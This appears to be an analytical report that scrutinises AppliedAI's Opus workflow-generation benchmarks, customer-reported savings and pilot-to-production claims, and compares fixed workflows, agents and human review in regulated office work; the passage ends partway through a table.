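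Coverage is the share of generated tasks that found a match. Kendall's tau compares the order of the matched tasks with their order in the reference. It is 1 if every pair of tasks is in the same order, −1 if every pair is reversed, and about 0 if the order is random. Dynamic time warping also compares order, but can stretch one sequence to fit the other. The team multiplied both order scores by coverage. Cosine similarity measures how close the matched tasks are in meaning. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short runs of words they share. Unmatched tasks score zero on both cosine similarity and BLEU.

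| System | Coverage | Kendall's tau | Time warping | Cosine | BLEU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus Large | 0.721 | 0.498 | 0.715 | 0.485 | 0.361 | 0.556 |
| Opus Small | 0.746 | 0.083 | 0.719 | 0.546 | 0.235 | 0.466 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.254 | 0.058 | 0.250 | 0.283 | 0.017 | 0.172 |
| o1-preview | 0.271 | 0.056 | 0.255 | 0.202 | 0.001 | 0.157 |
| GPT-4o | 0.208 | 0.005 | 0.195 | 0.264 | 0.005 | 0.135 |
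| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.083 | 0.202 | 0.078 | 0.209 | 0.012 | 0.117 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.108 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.142 | 0.011 | 0.093 |

In the paper's abstract, AppliedAI claims that Opus Large and Opus Small outperformed the best general models by 38% and 29%. These are differences in percentage points. Opus Large averaged 0.556 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.172, a gap of 0.384. Opus Large scored about 3.2 times as high as Claude, and Opus Small about 2.7 times, so the company understated its relative improvement.

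The average is a rough summary because the time-warping score adds almost no information beyond coverage. Dividing each system's time-warping score by its coverage gives between 0.94 and 0.99 for all seven, including Opus Small, which ordered its tasks badly. Dividing Kendall's tau by coverage gives Opus Small about 0.11, which means it put roughly 56% of task pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for random ordering and about 85% for Opus Large.

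Some of those reversals may be harmless. A coder can look for the facts before or after rating the risk, as long as both steps come before applying the billing rules. Swapping those two steps lowers a workflow's score but produces the same code. Kendall's tau doesn't distinguish that swap from applying the rules before rating the risk, which makes the workflow useless.

The table also contains errors. Since unmatched tasks score zero on cosine similarity and matched ones score at most 1, a model's average can't be higher than its coverage, but it is for every general model except o1-preview. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score for Kendall's tau is also above its coverage, which should be impossible for the same reason. If the coverage figures are the wrong ones, the general models did better than the table shows. For Opus, cosine similarity is about 0.7 times coverage, and the same ratio would put Claude's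 coverage at about 0.40, still far below 0.72.

### What only Opus had

All seven systems received the same prompt, but Opus also received sample patient records with identifying details removed, including doctors' notes, drug orders and lab results. It could also search the Work Knowledge Graph. Fagnoni, Altin and colleagues later acknowledged that the 2024 experiment had tested the general models "based solely on their intrinsic knowledge".

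This comparison poorly reflected the choice a hospital faced, even in 2024. A hospital using Claude for this job would have given it the coding manual and some sample records. Fagnoni and colleagues concluded that ordinary retrieval-augmented generation also fails at such work, but they reported no results for a general model with retrieval. They also didn't test Opus without its graph, or the graph with another developer's model, so the gain could have come from the graph, the fine-tuning, the patient records or some combination of them.

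A more serious worry is that the graph may have already contained the answer. Healthpoint, the hospital that helped map the coders' work, also supplied "detailed Workflow design, process and optimization data". Fagnoni and colleagues don't say whether any of this went into the graph before the test. But they write that Opus Small's high coverage depends on relevant knowledge in its graph, which suggests that even the smaller graph held some.

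The BLEU scores add to the suspicion. Opus Large scored 0.361 even though about 28% of its tasks had no match and counted as zero, so its matched tasks averaged about 0.50. People and language models seldom describe the same job in the same words. In the 2025 experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 0.18 against a reference it had written itself for essentially the same request. The two experiments may calculate BLEU differently, so the comparison is rough, but Opus apparently came closer to the wording of human coders than Claude came to its own. Most likely, the graph or the training data contained text very similar to the reference, though a shared template for describing tasks could account for some of the overlap.

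If so, Opus may be working as intended. It is supposed to reuse documented procedures, and a second hospital would benefit if the first hospital's process were already in the graph. But the experiment would then mostly measure how well Opus finds a procedure it already has. That would be weak evidence of how well it would work for an energy company whose procedures aren't in the graph.

### Missing tasks and missing checks

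Coverage is the share of a system's generated tasks that match the reference, so it doesn't penalise omissions. Suppose the reference has 20 tasks. A workflow with four tasks, all of which match, gets a perfect 1.0. A workflow with 25 tasks, of which 18 match, gets 0.72, although it includes 90% of the reference. A standard remedy is the F1 score, which combines the share of generated tasks that match with the share of reference tasks found. It would give the short workflow 0.33 and the long one 0.80.

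The paper doesn't report how many tasks each system generated, so we can't tell which systems this helped. But this can't explain why the general models did so badly, since about three quarters of Claude's tasks had no match. Some of those tasks may have been wrong. Others may have been sensible tasks that the reference left out, such as checking a patient's insurance, or parts of a reference task that Claude had split in two. Each reference task can be matched only once, so the second half of a split task counts as a failure.

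The experiment's omissions matter more to a regulated customer. Opus is supposed to propose where a person should check the results, but a workflow with no human review would have lost nothing on coverage. The experiment also ignored the instructions inside each task, which account for much of the difficulty in medical coding.

The ten trials show how a system performs on one job, and the paper gives only their average scores, not how much the scores varied. The difference in coverage between Opus Small and Opus Large (0.746 against 0.721) could easily be due to chance. SRH University of Applied Sciences Heidelberg oversaw the methodology and results, which is some protection against careless work, but the paper doesn't describe what the university checked.

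Despite these reservations, the large gap in coverage is fair evidence that in 2024 a system with relevant procedures in its database could reproduce a hospital's process much better than a general model relying only on its training.

### Requests with several aims

A manager might send Opus one message asking for ways to check invoices, approve holidays and answer complaints. In 2025, Fagnoni, Altin and colleagues tested their method for handling such messages. It first separates the message into aims, each with its own input, process and output, and then writes one workflow per aim. For comparison, they also gave each model the whole message and had it write the workflows directly.

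The team started with 1,000 services from 100 industries and built 100 requests for each number of aims from one to ten. It tested nine general-purpose models on separating the aims in a request, but the appendix has workflow scores for only eight. The team tested only three of those eight on workflows with up to ten aims, because it expected long answers to exceed the other models' output limits.

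Eight measures compared the text of each workflow with a reference, and GPT-4o marked each workflow out of 10. This table gives GPT-4o's overall mark, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, for the three models that completed every level.

| Model | One aim, direct | One aim, separated | Ten aims, direct | Ten aims, separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| o1 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
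| o3-mini | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

With ten aims, separation raised the mark by 68 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 49 for o3-mini and 39 for o1. The text measures improved too. Averaged over all the levels a model completed, the gains were 8 to 19 points on BLEU and up to 65 on cosine similarity. (AppliedAI again writes these differences as percentages.)

The benefit was much smaller for a customer who wants one workflow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from GPT-4o rose by 1 point, and DeepSeek R1's rose by 10. The scores for o3-mini got slightly worse on six of the eight text measures.

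### One workflow for ten aims

Part of the huge gain at ten aims comes from how the team scored missing workflows. The scoring pairs each generated workflow with a reference and gives every unpaired reference a zero. If a model returns no more workflows than there are references, the definition is:

score = √((sum of the squared similarities) ÷ (number of reference workflows))

A model that returns only one workflow for a request with ten aims therefore scores at most √(1/10), or about 0.32, even if that workflow is perfect.

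The published scores seem even lower than the square-root formula would give. Without separation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cosine similarity was 0.92 with one aim, 0.44 with two, 0.17 with five and 0.08 with ten. Multiplying each score by the number of aims gives nearly constant values of 0.92, 0.89, 0.87 and 0.84. We would expect this if Claude returned a single workflow every time and the team reported plain averages instead of using the formula. The highest possible score for one workflow at ten aims would then be 0.10.

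A low score is fair if the model was asked for ten workflows and returned one. The baseline evidently allowed several, because o1 reached a cosine similarity of 0.73 with ten aims, far higher than a single workflow could. But the scores can't show whether the baseline prompt explicitly asked for one workflow per aim. If it didn't, adding that instruction might have recovered much of the score Claude lost, without a new method.

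The results for o1 are better evidence that separation helps. It returned about eight of the ten workflows, if those resembled their references about as closely as they did with one aim. Two missing workflows would lower the mark GPT-4o gave from 0.67 to about 0.54, but the mark fell to 0.33. So the workflows o1 did return were probably worse, perhaps because it shortened them to fit them into one answer.

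Separating the aims gave each one its own call and a full output allowance. The experiment had no condition in which a model simply split the message into plain requests and answered them one at a time, so we can't tell whether AppliedAI's scheme of inputs, processes and outputs adds anything to that obvious approach.

### References written by the same models

In the 2025 test, each model wrote its own reference workflows, and human experts wrote none. The models answered every single-aim request separately before the team combined the requests. The team sensibly chose this method so that differences between models wouldn't be confused with the effect of separation.

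A good score shows only that the model reproduced its own reference. If a model always leaves out the doctor's review before a claim is refused, the review will be missing from both its reference and its answer, so the omission won't lower its score. The design also has a nearly built-in bias towards the separated method, which recreates the conditions under which the model wrote the references.

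The requests were easier than many real ones. Each stated its input, process and output, so the experiment didn't test the paper's advice to notice missing information and ask the customer about it. The team also drew the aims from a pool covering 100 industries, and unrelated aims are easy to tell apart. The aims in a hospital manual that covers both coding visits and appealing rejected claims would be harder to tell apart, because both jobs use the same documents and codes.

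The models may not have separated the aims themselves. When the number of aims rose from one to two, o1's error in separating them rose from 0.18 to 0.60, while GPT-4o's rose only from 0.21 to 0.25. If each model had worked from its own separated aims, o1's workflows should have worsened far more than GPT-4o's. But both models' cosine similarity scores fell by about 0.06, as did those of o3-mini, GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. One model probably separated the aims for all the others. If so, o1's results don't show that it could do the whole job alone.

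Oddly, the models seemed to get better at identifying inputs, processes and outputs as requests grew longer. The average error fell from 0.215 for requests with one aim to 0.130 for those with ten. Fagnoni, Altin and colleagues suggest that a richer request makes a model search more thoroughly. A more mundane explanation is that the error measure lets several extracted items match the same reference item, and a longer request offers more items to match. The measure also gives half credit to two phrases with nothing in common (a cosine similarity of 0).

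### How far to trust similarity scores

*WorkflowPerturb* (Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures how similarity scores change when a workflow gets worse by a known amount. Most of the team work at Microsoft, where they had spent over two years running a system that turns troubleshooting guides into workflows. Each change to the underlying model could produce a different workflow, and engineers had to decide whether it was still safe to use.

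The team used language models to remove, merge or reword about 10%, 30% or 50% of the steps in 4,973 reference workflows, then compared the 44,757 altered workflows with the originals. BERTScore, which AppliedAI also used in 2025, compares the meaning of words in context.

| Change | BLEU | BERTScore | Kendall's tau | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of steps missing | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
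| 30% missing | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 50% missing | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 50% merged | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 50% reworded | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Rewording half the steps in a workflow should not make it worse, but it lowers BLEU about as much as deleting 30% of them. The general models' very low BLEU scores in the medical-coding test are therefore weak evidence that their workflows were bad. Rewording doesn't affect Kendall's tau, but merging half the steps lowers it to 0.17, even though no work is removed. A model that writes fewer, broader tasks than the coders did could therefore lose many points. BERTScore rises as the share of missing steps grows from 30% to 50%, because Kanda and colleagues' version compares only as many steps as the shorter workflow has.

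GPT-4o does better. Its marks barely change with rewording but drop sharply when steps are missing, so they are probably the most trustworthy part of AppliedAI's 2025 results. But they barely distinguish a workflow missing 30% of its steps from one missing half. Workflows in the "10%" row usually lost more than 10% of their steps, because the typical workflow had six steps and the team always removed at least one. GPT-4o gave these workflows an average of 0.64, though they were often missing only one step. It gave AppliedAI's separated workflows about 0.7. The two teams gave GPT-4o different marking instructions, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a mark of 0.7 clearly doesn't rule out a missing step.

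The scores are less reliable for individual workflows than the averages suggest. Kanda and colleagues recommended an alarm for missing steps that goes off when the F1 score is below 0.75. It failed to go off for 41.6% of the workflows with 30% of their steps removed, and it went off for 21.5% of those in which half the steps had only been reworded. They advise companies to set alarm levels using their own approved workflows. An Opus customer that regenerates its workflows could do the same.

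All these measures treat every step alike. In the knee-scan workflow, deleting the doctor's review would change the score about as much as deleting a step that renames a file, even though only deleting the review could break California law.

About 86% of the workflows in *WorkflowPerturb* come from how-to articles and simulated household chores, and only 13 of the 4,973 have 20 steps or more, so the results may not carry over to long office processes. Kanda and colleagues didn't run any of the workflows either, so their results don't show whether a workflow with a score of 0.9 is more likely to work than one with 0.7.

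### Newer models and better tests

All the general models in AppliedAI's experiments date from 2024 or early 2025 and are now well out of date. Current models would probably write a much better coding workflow without reference material, and a better one still if given the hospital's manual. They can also write longer answers, so they should handle a request with ten aims more easily.

The versions of Opus in the medical-coding test are just as old. AppliedAI has since rebuilt the platform, and its Opus developer guide now says that workflows are designed by "Opus AI agents", which may or may not use the Large Work Model. But in mid-2026 the company still advertised the 38% and 29% figures on Opus' research page as a win over "state-of-the-art LLMs". The page listed four papers, the latest from November 2025, and none contained a newer comparison of Opus with other systems. No outside group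 appears to have published a test of Opus' workflow generation.

A better test would run the workflows. *FlowMind* (2026) does this with a benchmark called FlowBench, which executes each generated workflow on a variety of cases and checks only whether the outputs match known answers, so how unusual or convincing a workflow looks does not affect its score. The tasks in FlowBench are synthetic, but the approach would suit medical coding well, because each visit has a billing code that experienced coders can agree on.

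AppliedAI could test an Opus-generated workflow on 1,000 visits that Healthpoint's coders have already handled, then test a current general model on the same visits, giving it the same manual and sample records. If Opus got 950 right, the test would place its true accuracy within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%. Repeating the test at a hospital that had supplied nothing to the graph would show how much of the 2024 result depended on Healthpoint's data.

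## What customers and partners have reported from real use

AppliedAI's customers run actual workflows, which the company's experiments never did. When Opus went on general sale in October 2025, AppliedAI published before-and-after times for five kinds of work.

| Task | Before | With Opus | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy procurement (average) | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 24 |
| Vendor onboarding in manufacturing | 2 weeks | 5 minutes | 4,032 |
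| Coding an outpatient visit | 3 minutes | 30 seconds | 6 |
| Spotting a possible case of harm from a medicine | 15 minutes | 1 minute | 15 |
| Medical expert's questions and answers on a claim (average) | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 10 |

The vendor figure looks implausibly large next to the others. AppliedAI said in the same announcement that early adopters had reported productivity gains of up to 20 times, so the company doesn't seem to count this as a gain of 4,032 times. The two weeks almost certainly include a lot of waiting.

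The other four are easier to believe, though some cover only part of a job. If a claim takes ten days to settle, saving nine minutes of a medical expert's time helps the insurer but won't get the patient paid noticeably sooner. Once Opus has spotted a possible case of harm from a medicine, someone still has to investigate it.

AppliedAI didn't say who timed the work, how many cases were timed, or whether the 30 seconds for a visit include a coder's check. It reported that accuracy was 10–20% higher than with older automation software. A hospital whose coders work by hand can't tell from that comparison whether Opus would make more mistakes than they do.

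AppliedAI also chose which results to publish. It could have published the same five figures even if half of, say, 40 deployments had failed. The figures are fair evidence that Opus can do these tasks quickly for at least one customer, but they don't show what a typical customer saves or how often deployments fail.

### Customers with names

Infineum, a joint venture of ExxonMobil and Shell, is the only customer AppliedAI named in that announcement. Ryan Welton, a compliance manager there, said Opus had "challenged our pre-conceptions", and that processes with less human involvement could be faster and cheaper while controlling the same risks. A compliance manager has good reason to be wary of removing people from a process, so his support is some evidence in Opus's favor. But he gave no figures, and AppliedAI presumably chose the quotation.

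Wamda named three earlier clients in February 2025: the Abu Dhabi health group M42, the American law firm Morgan & Morgan and the British drug-safety firm Qinecsa. M42 is weaker evidence of demand than the other two because of its ties to AppliedAI's investors. Qinecsa's *Launching the next-generation Literature Management solution* (2023) announced a product for screening medical literature that Qinecsa had launched with AppliedAI. AppliedAI's figure for spotting possible harm from medicines may come from this work, though neither company has said so.

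Bolurfrushan, AppliedAI's founder, also told the press that the company had processed more than 4 million pages of American medical records in 2024. The figure doesn't show how much of the work was automated. Someone who reads a page a minute for eight hours a day gets through about 120,000 pages in 250 working days, so 34 people could have read all 4 million without AI. AppliedAI hasn't published how its AI and its human reviewers divided the work.

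NMC Healthcare, a private network of more than 70 medical facilities in the UAE, may turn out to be the largest named hospital customer. In an undated statement on its website, NMC Healthcare announced an agreement to deploy Opus, and its chief executive, David Hadley, said it would help support clinicians and "optimise operations". The statement describes plans but gives no results, and it doesn't specify which tasks Opus will do or how many of the facilities will use it.

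The evidence from banks and public bodies is weaker. EY mentions deployments at "multiple UAE banks" without naming any, and it has been discussing a joint sales effort with AppliedAI since 2025, so it has a reason to describe the company favourably. Gulf News reported AppliedAI's claim to have won business from "government-linked entities", also unnamed. MEVP called the telecoms group e& a "strategic partner" of AppliedAI, but e& is also an investor, and being a partner doesn't necessarily mean it uses the product.

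Insurance is the strangest gap in the customer reports, because AppliedAI's 2023 plan was to start there. Opus's page for insurers, *Less manual handling. More accuracy*, lists six kinds of work, from logging new claims to reconciling payments, but names no insurer that uses Opus for any of them. Customers in regulated industries often refuse to let suppliers name them, so AppliedAI may well have insurance customers it can't mention.

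### McKinsey's case at a chemicals company

The best-known result comes from a partnership that McKinsey and AppliedAI announced on 21 May 2026 (McKinsey, 2026). Under the agreement, McKinsey identifies workflows that cause delays, redesigns them with the client's staff and sets the rules for running them. AppliedAI supplies Opus, and McKinsey's AI arm, QuantumBlack, adds technical help.

McKinsey and AppliedAI gave the example of a "leading European chemicals manufacturer" that was slow and error-prone at vendor onboarding, which means collecting and checking a new supplier's details before buying from it. The data was scattered across several systems, and staff had to keep chasing people for replies. The two companies used Opus to automate data capture, compliance checks and messages to the other parties. They reported that manual effort fell by more than 99% and that the process went "from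 approximately two weeks to under five minutes of active processing".

The two weeks is elapsed time, including weekends and days when a file sits in somebody's inbox, while active processing time excludes that waiting.

Infineum's *Vendor Master Data Form* (2024) shows that some of the waiting is for information from vendors. Infineum needs a new vendor's details before it can start doing business, and it warns that it may ask the vendor for more information or documents. Even fast software can't check a document before the vendor sends it.

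Suppose, using invented numbers, that onboarding a vendor used to take 14 days, including four hours of staff work. The vendor took eight of those days to reply, and the file sat in a queue for most of the rest. If Opus removes the queue and does the work in five minutes, onboarding still takes about eight days, a reduction of 43%. If its automatic reminders also get the vendor to reply in three days, the reduction is 79%. Both would be good results, and McKinsey could describe either as "under five minutes of active processing".

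The 99% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how long the work took before. If it took four hours, a 99% reduction leaves 2.4 minutes of staff time per vendor, which could be enough to approve a straightforward application. But if one vendor in 20 needed an hour of staff time, perhaps because of a suspicious bank account, those cases alone would average three minutes per vendor. So either difficult cases are very rare, the old process took much more than four hours, or the figure excludes some work that people still do.

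A fair comparison would need the same measurements before and after.

| Measurement | Before Opus | With Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | About two weeks | No figure |
| Active processing time | No figure | Under five minutes |
| Staff time per vendor | No figure | Over 99% less |
| Error rate | No figure | "Materially improved" accuracy |
| Cost per vendor | No figure | No figure |
| Share of vendors sent to a person | No figure | No figure |

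The missing figures for Opus should be fairly easy to produce. Opus advertises on its page for insurers that the platform tracks cycle times, the share of cases it refers to people, and where exceptions cluster. It also offers to map customers' existing work and its costs before they automate anything, which would supply much of the data for the period before automation. Measuring errors would take more effort, because someone would have to check a sample of vendor records from before and after.

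Even complete figures wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from Opus, since McKinsey redesigned the process at the same time. A better form that rejected incomplete applications might have removed many of the follow-ups without AI. The chemicals company could have tested this by putting its new vendors through the redesigned process, half with its old software and half with Opus.

McKinsey has a financial reason to report good results. Its announcement ends with a notice that it has "a financial interest linked to the performance of AppliedAI", and Wamda listed McKinsey among the Series A investors. It also earns fees from the projects that such announcements attract. The figures may still be accurate, but a statement from the chemicals company would have been more convincing.

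The McKinsey case may not be new either, because AppliedAI had published a fall from two weeks to five minutes for "manufacturing vendor onboarding" seven months earlier. The two announcements probably describe one deployment. The client could be Infineum, which Fuels & Lubes' *Infineum launches Energy Applications Unit to boost sustainability initiatives* describes as a UK-based specialty chemicals company, but neither McKinsey nor AppliedAI has confirmed this. If the client is Infineum, the named customer, the October figure and the McKinsey case are a single piece of evidence.

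### Firstsource's two deployments

Firstsource (2026) reported results on 1 June from two live deployments with clients it didn't name. In one, Opus helps health insurers keep their records of doctors up to date, including licences, contact details and whether each doctor is in the insurer's network. The time per record fell from about 15 minutes to less than one. The other processes applications to an educational institution, checking that documents are complete and scoring applicants against a set of criteria. It cut the time per application from about eight minutes to about two.

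These times are more useful than McKinsey's because each pair seems to measure the same thing, but some of the summary figures don't match them. The announcement's headline gives a reduction in processing times of "over 95%", while the largest reduction in the text is "up to 93%". Firstsource claims that throughput rose 5 to 10 times, but going from eight minutes to two is only four times as fast. The claim could still be right if it refers to applications per employee, because Firstsource also reports up to 90% less manual effort, which would cut staff time per application from eight minutes to as little as 0.8.

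The time saved on doctors' records looks large enough to outweigh a fair number of mistakes. If correcting a bad record takes two hours, Opus would have to add errors to about 12% of records before corrections took up the 14 minutes it saves per record. Firstsource says data-entry errors fell but doesn't give a rate. The 12% figure counts only staff time, though, and a patient who relies on a wrong record could get a large bill from a doctor outside the network.

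Firstsource owns shares in AppliedAI and sells the joint service, so it benefits from good news about Opus. But it sent the announcement to India's two main stock exchanges, and a listed company takes some risk if it misleads them. It is therefore reasonable to believe that both deployments exist and save time. Bolurfrushan went further and said the results were "not edge cases". To support that, he would need to publish results from AppliedAI's other deployments, including any disappointing ones.

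Few customer results have been published since the January round. Opus' *Press releases and company news*, which lists coverage up to November 2026, includes only the McKinsey and Firstsource announcements. None of the papers on the Opus research page is about a customer's deployment.

### The claim about pilots

AppliedAI also said in its January funding announcement, published on Zawya, that "the majority of Opus pilots have transitioned to production settings". A pilot is a limited trial, and production normally means that a customer relies on the software for real work. Companies abandon many AI pilots, so the share that reached production could have been the most useful number in the announcement. But AppliedAI didn't disclose how many pilots there had been, so the majority could be two out of three or 90 out of 100. It also didn't disclose what it counted as production or how often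 the workflows made mistakes.

The definition of "production" matters because the move to it can be gradual. Opus' *See what AI is worth to procurement, before you build* advises customers to start with one workflow, run it in parallel with a person involved, and expand once it has proved itself. A company following this advice could process real suppliers through Opus while its staff still do most of the work the old way. AppliedAI might describe this as production even if the customer still considers it a pilot.

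Suppose ten customers try Opus. Nine run one pilot each and a large one runs 11, for a total of 20 pilots. Seven customers sign a paid contract. Of the ten, six, including the large one, put every workflow they tried into live use, two are still testing, and two have given up. Three of the six live customers use Opus for most of the cases it could handle, and two of those three still do a year later.

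| Definition of conversion | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The customer signed a paid contract | 7 of 10 customers | 70% |
| The customer uses Opus on live work | 6 of 10 customers | 60% |
| The same, leaving out customers still testing | 6 of 8 customers | 75% |
| The pilot led to live use | 16 of 20 pilots | 80% |
| Opus handles most of the customer's suitable cases | 3 of 10 customers | 30% |
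| It still does a year later | 2 of 10 customers | 20% |

AppliedAI could truthfully report that a majority had converted under the first four definitions, but not under the last two. Other companies make similar claims by different measures. The chief of Salient, which sells AI agents to financial institutions, said it had turned 100% of its pilots into paid deals, according to Fortune's *Salient's quiet AI boom* (2025). That figure can't be ranked against AppliedAI's "majority", because a customer can pay for software it barely uses.

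None of the definitions in the table includes accuracy, so a workflow counts as in production whether it wrongly refuses 0.1% of claims or 5%. AppliedAI said accuracy was "non-negotiable" in its production settings, but it gave no measurement of the accuracy customers got.

SiliconANGLE reported that until October 2025, AppliedAI worked more like a consultancy, selling Opus only to selected customers and closely supervising how they connected it to their systems. The January statement came about three months later, so most of the pilots that had reached production by then had probably received this help. Customers who now sign up online and build their own workflows may find it considerably harder to move from pilot to production.

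## Independent evidence on AI agents and human review in office work

AppliedAI's claim that most Opus pilots have reached production is impressive only if other companies' pilots usually don't. When AppliedAI announced its Asian offices in April 2026, it said that the "vast majority" of AI agent pilots in regulated industries fail to reach production, according to TechNode Global, but it gave no figure or source.

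### How many AI pilots stall

The best-known figure, that 95% of AI pilots fail, comes from Project NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) group that develops infrastructure for AI agents. In the first half of 2025 its researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, held 52 interviews and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences, according to Virtualization Review's *MIT report finds most AI business investments fail, reveals GenAI divide* (2025). The sample is in some doubt, because Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) gives it as 150 executives, 350 employees and 300 projects.

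It is also unclear what NANDA counted as a failure. Fortune describes the 95% as pilots that produced no discernible savings or profit. RCPmag's *Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Deliver ROI* (2025) ties the other 5% to custom AI tools that reached deployment. These tests are different, since a company can use a tool for years without the benefit showing in its accounts.

NANDA's other figures make the 5% harder to explain. According to BigDATAwire, projects with an outside partner reached deployment about 67% of the time and internal projects 33%. Any mix of the two would give an overall rate between 33% and 67%, so the 5% must be based on a much stricter definition of success or on different projects. BigDATAwire also criticised NANDA for not explaining how it calculated the 95%. If the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, it represents two or three organisations.

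AppliedAI is an outside partner to its customers, so 67% is the fairer comparison. By that measure, a "majority" of pilots reaching production would be about normal.

Deloitte polled more than 3,000 executives for its 2026 report. Its 25% figure is probably the share of companies that had moved at least 40% of their AI pilots into production, although The News International's headline, *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026), presents it as a share of pilots. The two shares can differ a lot. If four companies ran ten pilots each, and one moved six into production while the others moved three each, only one company in four would pass the 40% mark, but 15 of the 40 pilots (37.5%) would have reached production.

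Fortune also mentions a 2023 survey by Capgemini, a consultancy, which found that 88% of pilots failed to reach production, and a 2025 survey by S&P Global, which found that 42% of generative AI pilots were abandoned. The S&P figure, too, may describe companies that dropped most of their projects. A pilot still running after a year counts as a failure in Capgemini's survey but not in S&P's, which could explain much of the gap.

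More recent figures are somewhat better for large companies, AppliedAI's target customers. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. These figures don't give a success rate for pilots, because a company scaling up one agent may have abandoned nine others.

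AppliedAI's "vast majority" claim is therefore believable if success means a visible profit, but doubtful if it means that somebody uses the software. The headline rates also cover companies of all kinds, while AppliedAI was talking about regulated industries, where the rate could well be worse.

### Fixed workflows and freer agents

AppliedAI blames the failures on agents that work out their own steps, because regulators want decisions that a company can audit and reproduce. *FAOPs* (Shanghooshabad, 2026), whose author works at the bank JPMorgan Chase, makes a more careful version of this argument. It points out that audit trails, access limits and cost caps come from the workflow around a language model, not from the model itself. Malicious text in a document could trigger misuse of any tool available to the workflow step that reads it, so a step that can only read a file can do much less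 damage. The paper presents a theory with a worked example of a bank statement, so it supports the argument about control but has no data on how often either kind of system gets the answer right.

Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did run a comparison in *Compiled AI*. The lead researchers work at XY.AI Labs, a Californian company, and have an interest in their method succeeding. In this method, a language model writes the program for a workflow once, and the program must pass checks for security, syntax, execution and accuracy before anyone uses it. Ordinary code then determines what happens next and calls a model only for narrow jobs, such as reading a field from a messy document. This is close to what AppliedAI calls deterministic orchestration.

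The team tested it on 5,680 invoices with poor scans and hundreds of layouts. All the model-based methods used Claude Opus 4.5, so the differences in their results come from how the steps were organised. LangChain and AutoGen are popular toolkits for building agents.

| Method | Key fields right | Line items right | Time per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code with no model | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.0006 seconds |
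| Fixed code that calls a model | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 seconds |
| One direct request to the model | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6.3 seconds |
| LangChain | 80.0% | 75.6% | 6.2 seconds |
| AutoGen | 77.8% | 78.9% | 13.7 seconds |

Fixing the steps made no difference to accuracy on key fields such as the date and total. It improved accuracy on the individual lines of the invoice, but by only 1.5 percentage points over AutoGen. The speed advantage is also smaller than the median of 2.7 seconds suggests. The average was 10.3 seconds because about a tenth of the invoices needed retries, one of which took three minutes.

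The savings were much larger in a second test, with 400 requests that each required choosing the right software function and filling in its inputs. Writing the program used 9,600 tokens, and running it used none. Asking the model directly used 552 tokens each time, so the program used fewer tokens overall after about 17 runs. The program always gave identical results for identical inputs, while the model did so 95% of the time. The program was wrong for 16 of the 400 requests, but the checks could catch these failures before deployment. An insurer is unlikely to save this much, because a model has to read each doctor's note.

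Trooskens and colleagues' example from health insurance has the same weakness as the knee-scan workflow. A model reads a patient's chart, and code then approves or refuses a diabetes and weight-loss drug. An impossible blood-sugar value sends the case to a person, but if the model overlooks a diabetes diagnosis, the code may apply its rules consistently and still refuse the drug.

The best argument for freer agents is that the designer of a fixed workflow can't foresee everything. Trooskens and colleagues accept this, recommending agents for tasks whose steps only become clear during the work and calling accurate specification a fundamental difficulty of their own method. Invoices are a weak test of that difficulty because every invoice needs the same fields.

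The choice between a workflow and an agent depends heavily on how common unusual claims are. If a workflow got 98% of ordinary claims right but only 20% of unusual ones, and an agent got 93% of both, the workflow would do better overall when more than about 94% of claims were ordinary. It would do better still if it could recognise unusual claims and pass them to a person, which is probably how most insurers would use Opus.

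Agents are also getting better at following rules without a fixed plan. ORGWorld, a benchmark of simulated nine-hour workdays, tested 18 models on changing responsibilities under an organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models stayed below 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays*. Each day contains many tasks, so the success rate per task could be higher. If a day contained 20 independent tasks and a single mistake spoiled it, completing 69.6% of days would mean getting about 98% of tasks right. ORGWorld compares models with one another, so it doesn't show whether a fixed workflow would have handled the same days better.

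Trooskens and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners, 68% of whom let their AI agents take at most ten steps before a person stepped in. The survey predates the current models, and the limits may have loosened since.

### Whether human review catches the mistakes

Both approaches still leave mistakes for somebody to find. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to test an AI system and its reviewers together. They start with a target, such as getting 76% of cases right, and look for the smallest amount of human review that reaches it. Most of the team work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers.

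The paper's example is clinical audit. An agent gets a patient's record and a question, such as whether the patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. It has to find the right blood tests, apply the medical definition, answer yes, no, or one of two kinds of "can't tell", and give a confidence level. Answers above a chosen confidence level go through automatically, and the rest go to a clinician.

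The team ran 16 systems on 750 cases. They used half the cases to choose the confidence level for each system and the other half to test it. To pass, a system with its reviewers had to clear the 76% target even at the bottom of the margin of error. The last column below gives the lowest reviewer success rate at which the system would still pass.

| System | Right without review | Cases sent to a clinician | Right with review | Clinician must be right at least |
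|---|---|---|---|---|
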